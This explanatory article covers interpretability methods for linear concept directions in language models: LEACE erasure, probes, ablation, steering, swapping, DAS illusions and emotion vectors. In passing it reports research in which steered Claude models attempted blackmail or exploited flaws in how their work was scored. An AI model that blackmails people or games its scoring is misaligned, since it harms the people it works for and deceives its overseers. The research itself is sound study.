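The theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite comes from *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues. It states that if the class averages are equal, no linear probe trained with a convex loss can beat a constant guess. *LEACE* also proves the converse for the logistic loss, that the averages must be equal if no linear probe beats a constant guess.

In the first half of the proof, convexity of the loss implies that a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. If the classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, so guessing that score every time does at least as well as the probe. In the second half, the averages differ, so the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is not zero at the best constant guess. A small step from there lowers the loss and gives a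 probe that beats the constant guess.

To erase a yes-or-no concept, it is therefore enough to make δ zero, which requires removing only one direction. Many edits do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance. For two classes, the formula reduces to

x − δ × (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here μ is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance. The edit subtracts a multiple of δ from each activation, and the best probe's weights determine the multiple. In the two-coordinate example, with μ at zero, (x₁, x₂) becomes (0.8x₂, x₂), so the first coordinate keeps the noise it shares with the second. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also prevent linear probes from recovering the concept, but it would change the activations about twice as much, by 1.25 rather than 0.61.

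LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions for a concept with k classes. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance. If the seven days of the week lay on a circle, LEACE would remove the two dimensions of the plane containing that circle. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, LEACE never removes more than one direction for a yes-or-no concept, so the number of directions it removes doesn't measure how distributed a concept is either.

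Making the averages equal does not remove all the information about a concept. After 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, and nonlinear probes may also succeed after LEACE. Even a linear score can remain informative. Suppose a coordinate is 0 in all texts without the concept, 1 in three-quarters of the texts with it, and −3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so a logistic probe learns nothing from it. Yet when a text with the concept is compared with one without it, the coordinate is higher for the text with the concept 75% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that the theorem does not cover AUROC.

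### Does a concept keep the same direction?

An edit that removes δ from one set of texts may not work on another, because the difference of means may point in a different direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to affect how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Two were differences of means, one from contrasting examples and one from synthetic examples. For the same questions, type of hint and layer, their cosine similarity was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Random directions in spaces of this size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so the two vectors were partly aligned in the smaller Gemma model and not at all in Qwen. Vectors optimised for steering changed behaviour about as well as the differences of means, but were almost perpendicular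 to both in all three models. Directions found by one method for different hints were much more closely aligned.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) finds a similar problem with datasets. Orientation probes trained on two different datasets had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20, well below the similarities for other concepts.

A low cosine can also come from sampling error. Suppose δ has length 4 and each of 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 500 texts per class, two independent estimates of the same δ have a cosine of only about 0.49. Researchers should compare the cosine between two datasets with the cosine between two halves of one dataset. For trained probes, the correlation between their scores is a better guide than the cosine, as Ying and colleagues found for their truth probes.

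Directions can also change between layers. When Engels and colleagues used their layer-8 weekday probe to edit layer 6 of Mistral 7B, neither the old answer nor the new one was more likely on average. A probe confined to the plane they had found with the SAE, also at layer 8, still made the new answer clearly more likely. The plane had therefore changed little between the two layers, and the first probe had probably picked up something specific to layer 8.

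Context can matter even within one layer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements can move from the factual side of a direction to the non-factual side during a conversation, and vice versa. Adding the same vector can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. Information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed where it was, which suggests that the representations of the statements under discussion had moved, rather than the direction itself.

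## Does the model use the direction that a probe finds?

A probe reads activations without changing them, so it cannot show whether later layers use the direction it finds. To test this, researchers change the activations along that direction and measure the effect on the model's output.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let d be a direction of length 1, x the activation for one text and x′ the activation for another. The component of x along d is (d·x)d. Researchers can remove this component, add to it, or replace it with the component from the other text:

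ablation: x − (d·x)d
steering: x + αd
swapping: x + (d·x′ − d·x)d.

With d = (1, 0), x = (−1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1), ablation gives (0, 2), steering with α = 10 gives (9, 2), and swapping gives (3, 2).

Ablation tests whether the model needs the component. If removing it changes the output, the model normally depends on something there, though it may not be the concept. The replacement value can also change the output. If the component is always between 8 and 12, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never receive in ordinary use, so researchers often set it to its average instead. If the output stays the same, the model does not need the component for the behaviour tested. It may still use the concept, because other directions can carry the same information. This is a particular problem when the direction comes from a probe's weights, since a new linear probe can often still find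 the concept after that direction is removed.

Steering tests whether later layers can respond to the direction, so a change in behaviour does not show that the model ordinarily uses it. If steering fails, α may have been too small, or the behaviour may have no consistent direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between the activations of positive and negative training examples point in similar directions. *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes a common criticism that steering changes the length of activations and pushes them outside their normal range, which is a problem when α is too large. For example, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation makes the activation 41% longer.

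Swapping keeps the component at a value that the model produced for a real text. If the output changes as expected, the difference between the two texts along d is enough to cause the change. If it doesn't, the difference may still be enough for other texts. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, describes a hypothetical model that predicts whether people earn six figures. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its answer depends on gender. Swapping gender between two lawyers would not change the answer, even though the model uses gender for accountants.

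### When a direction encodes a concept

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, turned the swap into a formal condition. Let a(x) now be the activation for a text x at one layer, and let F stand for all the later layers. We can always split the activation into two parts,

a(x) = c(x) + r(x),

where c(x) is the component along d and r(x) is the remainder. The direction encodes a concept if c(x) depends only on the concept and r(x) depends only on everything else about the text.

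Suppose text A is "but her favorite color is" and text B is "but his favorite color is", and that they differ only in gender. If d encodes gender, r(A) and r(B) are equal, so

F(c(A) + r(B)) = F(a(A)).

Swapping the component from A into B must produce the output for A. This condition is slightly weaker than requiring r to contain no information about gender, because the swap still succeeds if r contains such information but the later layers ignore it.

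Fabien measured success by the probability of a word such as "pink":

success = (P(swapped) − P(B)) / (P(A) − P(B)).

If "pink" has a probability of 10% after text A, 2% after text B and 8% after the swap, the success rate is 0.75. The measure does not penalise a direction for carrying information beyond the concept, so swapping the whole activation would always score 1. Fabien therefore also tested the directions on unrelated concepts as a control.

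### Gender directions in GPT-J and GPT-2

Fabien tested gender directions at five of the 28 layers of GPT-J-6B, an older model with 4,096-dimensional activations. Fabien used 5 sentence patterns for training and 11 for testing. The training sentences resembled "She took", where the next word should be "her".

Ordinary probes failed to find a direction that the model used. Swapping along their weights worked almost as badly as swapping along the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". We would expect this if the probes had tilted away from the concept to cancel noise.

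A method called RLACE did much better. It looks for a direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from separating the two classes. Its direction also worked on harder sentences, such as those about favourite colours, and to some extent on French ones, although all the training sentences were in English. The difference of means did almost as well as RLACE and took far less computation.

Fabien also used gradient descent to find the direction that made swaps most successful. This direction did slightly better than RLACE's on gender. The same method did not work well for left-wing and right-wing politics, and worked only partly for detecting that a prompt was full of false facts. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the results for gender were similar, except that ordinary probes did better than in GPT-J.

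Fabien later became less confident in the trained directions. They worked much less well on ordinary web text in which a program had swapped the pronouns and names, while ablations based on the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce gender bias consistently on standard benchmarks. A direction can therefore control which pronoun comes next without meeting the formal condition, which requires it to contain everything about gender that affects the model's behaviour.

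### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports directions with broad effects on a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated attributes.

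The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In the prompt "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the readings along the vectors.

To test whether the vectors affected the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 64 activities, then gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74).

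They then steered the model on the tokens describing half of the activities, with vectors half as long as a typical activation. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77% of them after steering with "blissful" and about 15% after steering with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the correlation between a vector's activation and the original ratings predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85).

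That agreement is stronger evidence than one successful steering vector, because an arbitrary change to the activations would be unlikely to shift preferences in the predicted direction for so many emotions. But steering shows only that the vectors can change preferences. Measuring how much the model's preferences depend on them without steering would require ablation.

The test also relied on the model's stated preferences, which may not match its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering while four open-weight models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions changed the questionnaire answers and the behaviour in the tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on behaviour, including how often Claude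 resorted to blackmail or exploited flaws in how its work was scored.

### Why a readable direction may do nothing

A direction v can affect the output only through the later parts of the model that respond to it. If we add αv to an activation, the weighted sum of a neuron with input weights g changes by α(g·v). If v is perpendicular to the weights of every neuron and attention head that matters for an answer, steering along v has no effect on that answer, even though a probe may read v perfectly.

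In a May 2026 note, Anthropic described two features that seemed to represent "green". They came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of MLP layers. Both features were active when the model processed a question about the colour of grass, and both directly promoted words related to green. But suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

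Their connections to later features explained the difference. The first feature connected to features for naming colours, including one that made the model output "green". The second connected mainly to features for writing colour codes. When the question was instead about the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature could steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that works. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

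| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped, but Opus 4.7 was often wrong even with all the information, and ten groups is a small sample. The method also picked out one of several features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering with that feature made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while steering with the others did not.

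### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's experiments show that a vector can steer a model successfully without behaving like a concept. Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to make desired responses more likely. One task was to respond negatively to ordinary requests, such as writing a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. To limit unwanted changes, training also included a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions have changed.

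Olah proposed that "linear" means that a longer vector represents more of the same concept and that concepts combine by adding their vectors. The first experiment contradicts the first property, because each of four lengths of the same vector steered the model towards a different task, and only that task. The second experiment contradicts the other property, because the sum of two vectors steered the model towards a task unrelated to either vector's own.

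A few neurons are enough to produce such effects. For example, three ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(α − 1) − 2 × ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3),

which equals 1 when α is 2 but 0 when α is below 1 or above 3. Four groups of neurons with different thresholds could therefore respond to four lengths of the same vector. For the second experiment, let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of the two vectors. ReLU(s₁ − s₂) responds to the first vector alone, ReLU(s₂ − s₁) to the second alone, and ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1) only to both together. A large model has many nonlinear steps, and gradient descent can search for a vector that exploits them.

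One objection is that these vectors are unnatural because Hewitt optimised them to produce strange effects, whereas a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder starts from activations that the model produces on its own. Hewitt sees no reason to consider vectors from those methods more natural, arguing that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that a good definition of naturalness may exist, but asks those who rely on one to state it and show that it excludes these counterexamples.

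A definition could require that ordinary activations vary along the vector and reach the lengths used for steering. Hewitt's vectors might fail this test, but so might a difference of means multiplied by a large number. Hewitt agrees that the experiments do not rule out some directions being truly linear, but the experiments do make steering alone weak evidence that a direction represents a concept, especially when the direction was trained to steer.

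### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

Swapping avoids arbitrary lengths, but a swap along a trained direction can also give misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries x to the output. The first varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

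Suppose that x is 1 in one run and 5 in another, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we replace the first run's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the second run's, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the second run's output, even though the swap doesn't change the third neuron, which normally carries the signal. The runs differ along this direction only because the first neuron differs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second neuron, which is normally dormant.

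Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. The researchers swapped activations between sentences that listed the names in opposite orders. They looked for the best direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it so that swapping activations along it changes the output as intended. In the table, a shift of 100% removes the model's average preference for the correct name, and a larger shift reverses it.

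| What they swapped | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

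The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations cannot affect its output. The DAS direction in the MLP layer relied heavily on these dimensions. The DAS direction in the residual stream relied almost entirely on information that the name-copying heads could read, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation.

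They expect misleading directions in many MLP layers that lie between two components that pass information through the residual stream. They could still find one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In a larger GPT-2 model, similar swaps changed which city the model gave for a landmark, although swapping all the MLP's neurons had almost no effect. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not store it.

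### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction can include some of that variation. They also count a direction that changed only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since their own study of another model reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% shift matters even if few answers change, because several components often contribute to the same signal.

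Wu and colleagues also applied the test to the third neuron's direction in the copying network, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues call faithful. Removing the part of this direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction seems to fail the test.

This failure comes from the vector's length. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as the swapping formula requires, the output is 5 and the direction passes the test. But the misleading direction also passes, because this network has only one output and so any direction becomes the same one after the removal. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test works. The results from GPT-2 are more informative because its MLP output has 768 dimensions.

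Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that the swap might change only one of them. They find this unlikely, partly because the effect does not depend on the MLP's trained weights. Their view also assumes that an MLP layer is a meaningful unit, since rotating the copying network can make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues as a co-author of the version published in 2024.

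### How to check a swap

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and g the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, swapping the whole activation changes the output by g·Δ, and swapping only its component along a unit direction d changes the output by (g·d)(d·Δ). The effects of perpendicular directions that span the space add up to the effect of the whole. For example, if Δ = (3, −1) and g = (1, 1), swapping the first coordinate changes the output by 3, swapping the second changes it by −1, and swapping both changes it by 2. The first coordinate has a larger effect than the whole because the second partly cancels it.

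For one pair of texts, the largest effect of any single direction is

(|g| |Δ| + g·Δ) / 2,

which is about 3.2 in this example. The best direction lies halfway between g and Δ. If g and Δ are perpendicular, swapping the whole activation does nothing, but swapping along this direction still has an effect. A layer that contributes nothing as a whole can therefore contain a direction that seems important.

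DAS usually finds such directions because its training objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has the same effect as changing the entire input. On a film-review task, DAS directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, and they confirmed this across 14 models. Earlier in the network, DAS also found effects where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect.

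They recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation alongside that of any learned direction. In GPT-2, even swapping the faithful direction shifted the preference more than swapping the whole residual stream did (140.7% against 123.6%). A larger effect than the whole activation's does not prove that a direction is wrong, but it is not evidence that the direction isolates the concept better.

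Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers add at a token passes through it. They also recommend checking which components write to a direction and which read from it. Their residual direction passed both checks. The heads that signal the names' order wrote to it, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction.

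Ordinary probes and differences of means are less likely to give an inflated effect, because neither method uses the model's output to find a direction. The directions still need an intervention test, preferably on new kinds of sentence and with unrelated concepts as controls.
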